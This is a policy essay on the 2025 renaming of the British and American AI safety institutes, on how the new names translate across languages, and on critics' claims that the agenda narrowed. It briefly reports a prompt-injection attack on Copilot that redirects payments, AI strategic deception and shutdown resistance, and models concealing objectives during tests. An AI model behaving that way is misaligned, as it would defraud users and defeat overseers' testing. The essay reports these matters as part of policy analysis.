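# How other countries received the 2025 renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

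## The 2025 renamings and the English words safety and security

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies the harm they could do. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February and kept its initials, AISI. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

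Both bodies have counterparts abroad, chiefly in what was then the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). Those partners had to translate the new names and decide whether to explain the change at home or follow it. The translation is harder than an English speaker might expect, because several languages have a single word for safety and security. Chinese, for instance, ordinarily uses *anquan* (安全) for both.

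Some observers have read the renamings as a narrowing of the international agenda, others as an accurate label for work already under way, and others as evidence that a language with one word for both safety and security needs a second. These interpretations all rely on the wording of a few official texts from February and June 2025, which differ more than headlines at the time suggested.

### How the two institutes began

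Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, according to his Technology Secretary's letter to a House of Lords committee (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It opened on 2 November, as the first AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park. Its staff came from the Frontier AI Taskforce, a four-month-old government team, and the team's chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on. Ministers promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would look at all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

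The institute has never been a regulator. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ruled out declaring any system "safe" and left decisions about release to the companies. What the institute would do was run evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a system can do or how it behaves, in four areas:

- "dual-use" capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with chemical and biological science, that a malicious person could turn to harm;
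- societal impacts, among them biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation and psychological effects;
- the strength of the safeguards around a system;
- loss of control, where people can no longer effectively constrain what a system does.

Defenders of the later renaming could well have quoted a sentence from the same paper: "Both AI safety and security are in scope." So "safety" in the British institute's name covered deliberate harm from the beginning. It also covered bias, though the government was not quite consistent about this. For the Bletchley summit, it chose a narrower agenda of misuse (the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm) and loss of control, and proposed to leave misinformation, bias and discrimination to existing international forums.

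The American institute dates from the same week. Under an executive order that President Biden had just signed, the Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its tasks included setting standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The department also wanted it to "align and coordinate" with similar institutes in allied countries, and named the British one.

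### Paris, Munich and Westminster

Britain renamed its institute at the end of a week that had begun with the AI Action Summit in Paris. On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told delegates there that his subject was AI opportunity, and that AI safety had been the theme of an earlier summit (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He then said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a phrase the Spectator put at the head of its transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

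Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the summit's declaration, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, but Britain and the United States did not. The analysis attributes their refusals to very different reasons: the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and diversity, while the British government wanted more practical clarity on global governance and closer attention to national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

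Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference. In a video interview by Brooksl, he said that the Paris text had not addressed his national security concerns, and that he was "rebranding" the institute to be honest with the public about what it was doing. National security was Britain's stated reason both for not signing and for the new name, whatever part American pressure played.

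In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists were studying how AI might assist with chemical and biological weapons, how malicious actors could use it in cyber-attacks, and how it "could undermine human control". Citing the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he said risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He added that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic, and that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards.

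The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples, all things that people do with AI. It does not mention loss of control, so anyone who read only the release would have missed that topic. The omission matters because journalists received the release before Kyle spoke, and some of the first reports relied on it.

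A new criminal misuse team was a substantive change. It would work with the Home Office, the British interior ministry, on crime and security, and one of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also announced work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier AI, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Britain would not publish the results but would share them with its allies.

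Kyle also said in Munich that the institute's staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. Ten days later, on 24 February, he made the point more softly in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), saying that the team's work "doesn't centre on" these matters. He said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance. He also said the new name better reflected the team's essential remit and the priorities it had always had.

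That last claim is hard to reconcile fully with the founding paper. The 2023 list of evaluation priorities included biased outputs and discrimination, in the second of its four areas. It did not include freedom of speech, so Kyle was excluding something the institute had not listed as a priority. The list also included privacy, manipulation and psychological harm, which Kyle neither kept nor dropped by name. His claim fits the other three areas much better.

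On the day of the written statement, Kyle also wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons select committee on science, innovation and technology. The letter mostly repeats the Munich announcement, including the argument that the change matched what the public would expect of such a body. But Kyle (2025) also included the warning about risks from the models themselves, as he had in the written statement. Only the press release, of the four British texts, omits that warning. In these texts, the government neither asked partner institutes to change their names nor suggested how they should translate the new British name.

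The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, and its mission statement now contains neither "safety" nor "security". The statement says that the institute exists to help governments understand, on a scientific basis, what dangers advanced AI may bring.

### Standards and innovation in Washington

The American institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. At the end of May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that name, citing two people familiar with the plan. One of them had seen a draft press release in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities, including its international work. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the date comes from Carvao (2025), written the next day).

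Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that national security had too long served as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. He said innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards", yet the center would make sure that commercial systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao called the language somewhat contradictory, which seems fair. Lutnick most likely wanted to keep the testing for national security but end whatever he regarded as regulation under that name.

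The statement is clearer about the center's tasks. The center would lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would assess American and adversary systems, and check the adversary systems for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour. It would also be industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research, which developers would take part in under voluntary agreements. The center would stay inside NIST. The statement does not mention losing control of advanced systems, which Kyle discussed, although the words "such as" could include that risk.

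Lutnick's department told the center to represent American interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. In 2023 the department had wanted its institute to align its work with that of allied institutes. A partner with its own AI rules, such as the European Union, could now find that its American counterpart in technical testing also had orders to oppose those rules. This is a larger change for partners than the removal of "safety" from the institute's name, and the British announcement contains nothing like it.

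Almost a year later, on 29 May 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which became the NIST AI Consortium. NIST had first announced this research group, made up of more than 280 outside organisations, in 2023. It attributed the new name to a wider scope, with more attention to measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI. The National reported the change in the context of the 2024 Republican platform, which promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, much of the earlier work would continue. The agency's list of aims for the group includes "security" but not "safety". Bias, once treated as part of safety, remains in the title of one of the six task groups, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, which works on the use of language models in intelligence analysis.

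### What the two words mean

In English-language AI policy, safety usually means freedom from unacceptable harm caused by a system, including unintended harm. Security means protection against deliberate threats. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent alone and illustrates the difference with a problem from computer networking.

Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob recomputes it from what he received, and if the two numbers differ, he knows an error occurred. The checksum is a safety measure. It doesn't stop Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, because she can alter the message and compute a new checksum by the same rule. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on both the message and a secret key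 that only she and Bob hold. Eve cannot forge that code without the key. The code is a security measure because, unlike the checksum, it protects against an opponent.

The three computer scientists define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They note that a medical system may be well protected against data theft and still be unsafe because of biases embedded in it.

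By these definitions, Kyle's list only partly fits the institute's new name. Bias, which he excluded, is a safety matter, but so is loss of control when it comes from a system with badly specified goals, and he kept that. Misuse is hard to classify, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. A person who asks a model for help with a chemical weapon intends harm, which suggests security. But Lin and colleagues define security as protecting the AI system from attackers, and this person may not need to attack the system to endanger the public. They also note that the International AI Safety Report counts malicious use under safety. Since established usage allows misuse under either word, a minister could replace one with the other and still keep weapons and cyber-attacks on the institute's list.

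### Which security

"Security" can also mean either cybersecurity (the protection of computer systems and data) or national security (the protection of the state and its people). Early press reports differed on which was meant.

TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* treated "security" as cybersecurity in its headline, though the article also included fraud and chemical weapons. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described the focus as moving to cybersecurity and crime, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* highlighted cyber-attacks, cyber fraud and other cybercrime. A TechCrunch report that circulated through Slashdot's *UK Drops 'Safety' From Its AI Body, Inks Partnership With Anthropic* combined the two meanings, using the word "cybersecurity" and then explaining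 it with the government's words about national security and crime. Maginative's *UK Rebrands AI Safety Institute to Focus on National Security Risks* treated "security" as national security.

Reporters also disagreed about whether the remit had grown or shrunk. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a broader role that added fraud and child sexual abuse to the existential risks the institute already studied. In Fortune, Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) said that the institute had dropped societal risks and no longer appeared to be concerned with AI "running amok". Both articles first went online at about 12:01 a.m. London time on the day of the speech. Meyer's inference about loss of control was reasonable given the press release, but the speech contradicts it.

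In the official texts, "security" seems to mean national security, in a broad sense that includes serious crime, rather than cybersecurity. Kyle spoke of risks to people, their way of life and the country's sovereignty, and he named the National Cyber Security Centre as one source of expertise among several. The broader sense also covers biological weapons, which are not a cybersecurity problem. However, a foreign official who relied on the trade press could easily have taken "security" to mean cybersecurity, and would then have described the institute too narrowly at home.

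Only the British government put "security" in a new name. The word appears often in Lutnick's statement, in both senses, but the American title uses "standards" and "innovation" instead. The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. A translator whose language has one word for both can easily translate the American change, because different words replace "safety", but may end up giving the British institute the same name before and after its renaming.

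## How the new names read in other languages

On the day of Kyle's speech in Munich, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, claimed in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that English is one of the few languages that separate safety from security. It contrasted English with Chinese, which uses *anquan* for both. The group mentioned this in passing while arguing about risks it feared the institute would neglect. But if the claim is right, most foreign officials had no easy way to report the British change in their own language, and their silence about it might need no political explanation.

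The table gives the British institute's old and new names, "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute", in six languages, along with the new name of the US center. An asterisk marks a literal translation made for this comparison, and the other names come from official pages or the press. The Korean and Japanese entries under "AI Safety Institute" are the names of those countries' own institutes.

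| Language | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | AI安全研究院* | AI安全研究院 | AI标准与创新中心* |
| German | KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* | KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* | Zentrum für KI-Standards und Innovation* |
| French | Institut de sécurité de l'IA* | Institut de sécurité de l'IA | Centre pour les normes et l'innovation en IA* |
| Korean | AI안전연구소 | AI보안연구소* or AI안보연구소* | AI표준혁신센터* |
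| Japanese | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート | AIセキュリティ・インスティテュート* or AI安全保障研究所* | AI標準・イノベーションセンター* |
| Arabic | معهد سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي* | معهد أمن الذكاء الاصطناعي | مركز معايير وابتكار الذكاء الاصطناعي |

### Chinese, German and Polish

Chinese uses the same word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". "The AI Safety Institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute" therefore becomes AI安全研究院更名为AI安全研究院, "the AI *anquan* institute changed its name to the AI *anquan* institute". A reader who doesn't know English couldn't tell what had changed and would probably suspect a misprint.

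One way round this is to add the English name. UDN's *英國加碼AI安全投資 防範網攻與生物威脅*, a Taiwanese news report of October 2026 on new British funding, calls the institute AI安全研究院 and puts "AI Security Institute" in brackets. This helps only readers who know some English, and even they learn only the current name, because UDN did not mention the old one.

UDN took its story from the news agency AFP, whose English text appears in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AFP wrote that concerns about AI safety had escalated after models were involved in "security incidents during testing". UDN used 安全 for both "safety" and "security", so the Chinese sentence lacks the change of word that might make an English reader wonder how a security incident relates to safety.

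The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either "safety" or "security". Zhao (2026), a Chinese computer scientist at Wuhan University, deals with this by keeping both names of the institute in English in his Chinese account of the renaming, *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"). He also writes "safety" and "security" in English when he explains that the initials stayed the same while the key noun changed. He does translate the name of the AI Safety Summit, where the distinction doesn't matter, using 安全 for "safety" and giving the English in brackets.

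Chinese writers can specify which kind of security they mean. National security is 国家安全 and cybersecurity is usually 网络安全, each with a word in front of *anquan* to narrow it. According to Zhao, however, Chinese technical writing has no settled general word for security that excludes safety. A translator who put "national" or "cyber" into the British institute's name would add something that the English name doesn't contain. Chinese also has a separate word, 安保 (*anbao*), for protective security. Zhao's example of its use is a liaison arrangement between the Chinese embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and Chinese companies there. He would like engineers to adopt the word, but at present a reader would hardly expect it in the name of an AI institute.

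German has the same difficulty, because *Sicherheit* means both "safety" and "security". Translated into German, the British renaming becomes "Das KI-Sicherheitsinstitut heißt jetzt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut", in which the old and new names are identical. *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK*, a report in the Austrian magazine Trend, avoids the problem by printing "AI Security Institute (AISI)" in English. It otherwise uses German terms, with *KI-Sicherheitsforschung* for the research, *Sicherheitsrisiken* for the risks, and *sicher* for what a minister hopes future AI will be. A reader who knows no English would take the institute's name as a foreign label and have no reason to connect it with a change.

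The change of name may be even harder to notice in Polish. TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* translates the British institute's name in full as *Instytut Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji*, and uses *bezpieczeństwo* for both the safety of AI and the security of the state. TVN24 added only the initials AISI, which did not change in 2025. It also reported that the institute dates from 2023, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the institute had always had its present name.

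### Two French words that change places

French has both *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but which of them means "safety" depends on the industry. In aviation, *sécurité* is the prevention of accidents, and *sûreté* is protection against hijackers and saboteurs. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* is the prevention of accidents at the plant, while *sécurité* includes protection against malicious acts.

A French official using these two words to show the British change could follow the nuclear pattern and write "l'Institut de sûreté de l'IA est devenu l'Institut de sécurité de l'IA", or follow the aviation pattern and reverse the two names. Both versions are constructed for illustration. A French reader would see that the name had changed, but would have to know which pattern the official had followed to tell whether it had changed from safety to security or the reverse.

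The published French translation of a Reuters report uses *sécurité* for both "safety" and "security". The report, James's *Le Royaume-Uni a désormais accès aux tests de sécurité des derniers modèles*, says the British institute has gained access to new models. Reuters translated it by machine, and the English text appears in The Indian Express as *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In the French, "AI Security Institute" becomes *Institut britannique de sécurité de l'IA*, and "AI safety" becomes *sécurité de l'IA*. The minister's wish to "help keep people safe" is translated using *la sécurité des personnes*. A later quotation from him leaves the institute's name in English, so French readers see two names for the same institute.

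This is weak evidence of what a human translator would choose. A specialist might well prefer *sûreté* for AI safety, by analogy with nuclear plants. But this is the French version of the report on the financial site Boursorama, and readers there would not see the distinction that French can make.

### Korean and Japanese translators have to choose

The Korean word for "safety" is 안전 (*anjeon*), which nobody would use for the new British name. But a translator has to choose between two words for "security": 보안 (*boan*), the technical protection of systems and data, and 안보 (*anbo*), the security of the nation. The two words have the same syllables in opposite order.

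ZDNet Korea used all three words in one sentence about a workshop in Seoul. Korea's AI Safety Institute held the workshop with two American research organisations, RAND and MITRE, and the US State Department sponsored it. The reporter described the subject as a way of managing risk that centred on the 안전 (safety) of AI systems and also included 보안 (security) and 국가안보 (national security).

Most of the workshop's first day was about 보안, and the examples illustrate what the word suggests to a Korean reader. RAND's speaker recommended dividing a network into segments to stop hidden malicious code, and encrypting a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour). MITRE's speaker described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which consults a user's email when it answers. An attacker sends the user a message containing an instruction to direct payments to a particular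 address. When Copilot reads the message, it can follow the instruction and redirect the payments.

Korean readers will expect Britain's institute to work on cybersecurity if its name is translated as AI보안연구소, and on defence and intelligence if it is translated as AI안보연구소. No published Korean version of the new British name settles which word to use, and neither word covers everything that Kyle, in his letter to the Commons committee, called "serious AI risks with security implications". 안보 suits chemical and biological weapons and 보안 suits cyber-attacks, but child sexual abuse doesn't fit comfortably under either. The official texts point to national security in a broad sense, so 안보 is probably the better choice, but a translator who relied on the British trade press could easily have picked 보안.

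English-language journalists also disagreed about what "security" meant in the new name. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) was among the articles that took it to mean national security. An English writer can print "AI Security Institute" without choosing a meaning, but a Korean writer who translates the name has to choose one, and readers will not know that there was another.

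Japanese translators can leave the meaning of "security" open by borrowing the English word. Japan's own institute already has an English name written in Japanese script, AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (*AI sēfuti insutityūto*). Following that pattern, the British institute would be AIセキュリティ・インスティテュート, with the loanword *sekyuriti*. A Japanese reader would see at once that "security" had replaced "safety". To say "national security", a translator would need 安全保障 (*anzen hoshō*), which includes 安全, the same characters as Chinese *anquan*.

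The loanword セキュリティ ("security") has a more specific meaning than it appears to, judging by how the Japanese institute uses it. In Japan AISI's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), the word mostly concerns attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. Since February 2025 the institute has held four meetings on "AI security", a term it describes as not yet having a settled definition. They covered how to harden AI systems against cyber-attack and the vulnerability of social systems that have AI built into them. When the institute means national security, it uses 安全保障 instead. For example, it notes that the scope of AI safety in different countries runs from the セキュリティ of the systems themselves to law and personal data, and that in the United States it also includes 安全保障. A Japanese reader who saw AIセキュリティ in the British name would therefore probably think first of protecting AI systems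 from attackers, and only later, if at all, of biological weapons.

Japan AISI did not have to translate the new British name in its own report, which calls the institute 英国AISI ("UK AISI"). The new vocabulary may be reflected in the report's description of an international forum that Japan AISI helped organise in January 2026. There it refers to the national bodies responsible for AI安全性／セキュリティ ("AI safety/security"). That phrase would cover Britain's institute under either name, although the report doesn't explain the slash.

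### Arabic and Romanian

Arabic has separate words for safety (*salama*, سلامة) and security (*amn*, أمن), so the British change translates easily. A 2026 New York Times article by Satariano and Mozur offers a good comparison across languages. Asharq Al-Awsat published it in Arabic, The Indian Express in English as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and La Nación in Spanish as *Un laboratorio del gobierno de Gran Bretaña busca los peligros que acechan*.

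Spanish, much like Polish, uses one word for both safety and security. The institute is the *Instituto de Seguridad de la IA*, and worries about AI safety are also described with *seguridad*. Arabic uses *amn* (security) in the institute's name and *salama* (safety) for worries about AI safety, so the old and new names would be plainly different.

The Arabic translator did not always distinguish safety from security, although Arabic has a word for each. The English article describes "major safety gaps" in the models the institute tested, which the Arabic renders as gaps of *amn* (security). The New York Times withheld the name of one AI system "for safety reasons", and the translator used *amn* there too. These choices make the Arabic article sound somewhat more concerned with security than the English.

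Romanian is a closer test of the claim about English, because it is an official language of the European Union, which belongs to the Network. Mediafax's *Silicon Valley are un nou rival* uses *siguranță* for AI safety, including the subject of the Bletchley summit, and *securitate* for the security of AI models. A translator could therefore write that the *Institutul pentru Siguranța AI* had become the *Institutul pentru Securitatea AI* (both literal renderings made for this comparison), and readers would understand the difference without a note. The article instead leaves "AI Security Institute" in English and says the institute started in 2023, without mentioning an earlier name.

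A general word for security also doesn't show which kind of security is meant. At the end of the article, Mediafax argues that AI should be judged by its effects on people as well as from the standpoint of *securitate informatică* (computer security). A Romanian reader could get the same narrow idea of the subject as a reader of the British trade press.

### Standards and innovation in translation

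The American change is much easier to translate. "Standards" and "innovation" have everyday equivalents in all six languages in the table, none of which could be mistaken for a word meaning safety. Chinese and German readers who knew the old American name would notice that 安全 or *Sicherheit* was gone, but they could not see any change in a fully translated British name.

On 5 June 2025, two days after Lutnick's announcement, ZDNet Korea reported in a headline that America's AI안전연구소 had relaunched under an "innovation" (혁신) sign, and asked whether Trump-style deregulation was now starting in earnest. The headline included the Korean words for "safety" (안전) and "innovation" but left out "standards", which makes the change seem more like a straight exchange of safety for innovation than the full English name does.

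Someone who followed both renamings in Polish or German might conclude that Britain had carried on as before while the United States had given up on safety. The official texts do not support so sharp a contrast, since Kyle ruled out some topics for the British institute and Lutnick kept the American institute's testing for national security.

Readers can also miss the American change for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. Satariano and Mozur described the center as America's "own AI safety group" before giving its name. The Arabic version does the same, using *salama* (safety) in the description, followed by the new name, مركز معايير وابتكار الذكاء الاصطناعي. A reader could take the center for a safety institute with an unusual title, which may fairly describe part of its work.

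Japan AISI's annual report, dated 31 March 2026, uses the same abbreviation for both institutes. It compares Japan AISI's staff of about 30 with roughly 60 at 米国AISI ("US AISI") and 200 at 英国AISI ("UK AISI"). The British initials were still correct, but the American ones had been out of date for almost ten months. A Japanese reader of that passage would not learn that either institute had changed its name. "AISI" may be no more than a convenient label here, since it is also the Japanese institute's own abbreviation and the report uses it for such bodies in general.

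### Which partners the claim fits

The Center for AI Policy was right about Chinese, at least as people ordinarily use it in discussions of AI, but wrong to suggest that few other languages distinguish "safety" from "security" as English does. Of the nine foreign languages considered here, Arabic, Romanian, Korean and Japanese can clearly show the British change from one word to the other, and French can show it less clearly. Nine languages are a small sample, and specialists might choose different words from those in general use. But the sample includes Korean and Japanese, two of the main languages in which partner institutes work, and neither is among the "languages that never split the words".

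Only some members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have to translate "safety" and "security" with the same word. Australia, Kenya and Singapore conduct government business in English, and Canada does so in English and French, so their officials could repeat the new British name. The European Union is a single member with 24 official languages, including Polish, which has one word for both ideas, and Romanian, which has two. Chinese is the usual example of a language with one word, but China is not a member.

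Language can explain only part of the partners' silence about the British renaming. A German-speaking official may have had no sensible way to translate the change, but Korean and Japanese officials had words for it. The Korean official would have needed to decide what Britain meant by "security", and waiting for Britain to clarify, or using the initials in the meantime, would have been a reasonable way to avoid that decision.

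## The view that the renamings narrowed the agenda

An official in Seoul or Tokyo who had found a word for the new British name still had to judge whether the change mattered. Several researchers and campaigners thought it did. They argued that Britain and the United States were cutting back the range of dangers their institutes would study, and some feared for international work as well. No critic makes the whole case alone, but their arguments fit together as four claims:

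1. Staff, ministers and outsiders take an institute's name as a guide to which harms count.
2. The word "security" favours harms with a perpetrator, such as a hacker or a terrorist.
3. Accidents, unreliable systems, discrimination and loss of control therefore receive less attention.
4. Partners that relied on British and American leadership narrow their own work in turn.

The move from name to work is the weakest part, because an institute can change its name and carry on with the same experiments.

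### What a name tells people

Three Harvard writers, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), argue in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the way people describe an institution reflects how they understand its purpose. They associate the old American name with public accountability and the reduction of long-term risk, and the new one with innovation, speed and global competitiveness. They connect the new priorities with a proposal that OpenAI sent to the White House in March 2025. OpenAI wanted the government to turn the institute into a single "front door" for AI companies, partly to spare them a patchwork of state laws. Less than three months later, Lutnick gave the center a very similar role, although this doesn't prove that the proposal caused the change.

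Their argument is more about priorities than about the word "security", which does not appear in the American name. They accept that a security approach is measurable but call it "potentially narrow". They don't discuss the national security testing that Lutnick assigned to the center, and this omission makes the center's new priorities look less related to risk than they are.

The Center for AI Policy concluded from the British government's examples that the institute would now study only harms with "a clear perpetrator", and feared that it would neglect malfunction. The group contrasted aviation safety with airport security, and argued that studying misuse alone is like ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. It said that people will probably hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and that a failure in a water supply, an electricity grid or a financial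 market could be devastating even if nobody intended it. It added that AI had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down.

The comparison with aviation works well for malfunctions. But one organisation can check the aircraft while another screens the people who board it, so an AI security institute would leave a gap only if nobody else examined AI malfunctions. Kyle made a similar argument about bias, which he assigned to other programmes in his department.

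The Center for AI Policy acknowledged that a new name does not necessarily change an institute's work. It told American policymakers that copying the British name would be fine as long as their institute kept working on both misuse and technical faults.

Some specialists also use "security" more broadly than the group assumed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes methods to contain and control AI agents that may be malicious. In that usage the AI system can be the attacker, so loss of control counts as a security problem. An ordinary malfunction, such as a program misjudging tomorrow's demand for electricity, still doesn't count because no malice is involved, and the fear of neglect is more plausible for failures of that kind.

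### Objections from several directions

In Britain, many of the objections were about discrimination. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, as "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the renamed institute's scope. A longer statement in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* called the change a significant narrowing, out of step with what the public wanted. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reported that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, had accused the technology department of downgrading its safety and ethics standards.

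These critics had evidence beyond the change of name. In the founding paper, the UK government had said that its tests of societal impact would build on work by organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute. Meyer noted that the AI Safety Institute had also invited grant applications on societal topics, including the risk that AI would reinforce biases when used in transport or emergency services.

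Birtwistle raised the subject again in October 2025, in oral evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025, uncorrected transcript). He cited the narrowing "from safety to security" as one of several signs of a deregulatory attitude. Later he gave two examples of discrimination by automated systems, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and a recruitment tool that Amazon withdrew. The British institute probably wouldn't have tested either system, since its founding paper concentrated on the most advanced AI. But Birtwistle added that businesses can now buy software to scan job applications, often built on a large language model. A bias in one advanced model could therefore affect applicants at many companies.

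Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, an American research institute, was worried by the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which she took as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence. She argued that such models are open to cyber-attack and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used in their training. She welcomed the prospect of the institute investigating these risks, but feared that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" would approve the systems before they were ready. Her complaint was more about the quality of the testing than its range. She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships, which would be hard for an institute that tests new models with the companies' cooperation.

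*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists both renamings among the signs of a retreat from verification, along with the change in the international summits' theme from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. Seth and Sankarapu are concerned that laws increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while most testers can observe only what the model does. A model that conceals an objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that has none. They therefore want testers to examine models' internal workings as well.

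They accept that each renaming had its own cause, and claim only that checking models for catastrophic risks before release was losing its place as the dominant public theme. They also report that the British institute and several private testers had gained more access to unreleased models. By their account, then, testing of models' behaviour was growing while official statements emphasised it less.

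Some people who wanted less attention to risk also complained that the agenda was narrow. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a policy research group, said she would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute", a global hub for good practice in using AI. She thought the institute had always dealt mainly with extreme risks such as biological weapons, and that the new name made little difference.

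The critics disagree about what Britain gave up. Birtwistle thought it was work on discrimination, the Center for AI Policy thought it was work on malfunction, and Seth and Sankarapu thought catastrophic risk was becoming less prominent. Bhatti thought Britain had given up almost nothing. A partner government could learn from them that many people were unhappy, but not which of its own projects might lose British support.

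### Fewer harms or fewer causes

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "narrowing", which can mean three things. An institute may study fewer kinds of harm, for example by dropping discrimination and keeping mass poisoning. It may study fewer kinds of causes, for example by examining a blackout caused by hackers but not the same blackout caused by a faulty program. Or fewer countries, and fewer people within them, may have a say in the institute's research and see its findings.

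Kyle's exclusion of bias narrowed the range of harms the institute covers. The word "security" didn't require this exclusion, because discrimination can be deliberate. An employer might, for example, set up a recruitment tool to reject older applicants. Kyle ruled out having the institute decide what counts as discrimination, whether intentional or not. But he also widened the range of harms by giving the institute work on fraud and child sexual abuse, neither of which the government had named among its evaluation priorities in 2023.

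It was unclear whether the institute's new agenda still covered disinformation. Bhatti assumed that the institute would no longer commit to work on it. But in 2023 the government had grouped large-scale disinformation campaigns with weapons and cybercrime as possible malicious uses of AI, so an institute concerned with people who misuse AI could easily have kept the subject. Kyle did not mention disinformation in his speech, his written statement or his letter to the Commons committee.

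Whether the renamings reduced the kinds of causes of harm on the agenda depends partly on what "safety" meant before. The law scholar Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as covering all intended and unintended risks, and AI security as protection from external threats and malicious actors. By her definitions, a move from safety to security can only narrow the agenda. Lin and colleagues use "safety" only for unintended harm, so by their definition the same move would replace one set of causes with another.

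Rachovitsa also claims that both renamed bodies now deal only with security risks. If she means security in her own sense, this is too strong for Britain, because Kyle said in Munich that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. She lists the three groups of risk in the International AI Safety Report: malicious use, malfunctions (including unreliability, bias and loss of control) and systemic risks, such as those to jobs, privacy and the environment. Kyle kept malicious use and loss of control on the institute's agenda, excluded bias, and did not say what would happen to work on unreliable systems. Of the systemic risks Rachovitsa names, only privacy was among the institute's evaluation priorities in 2023.

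### Fewer countries with a say

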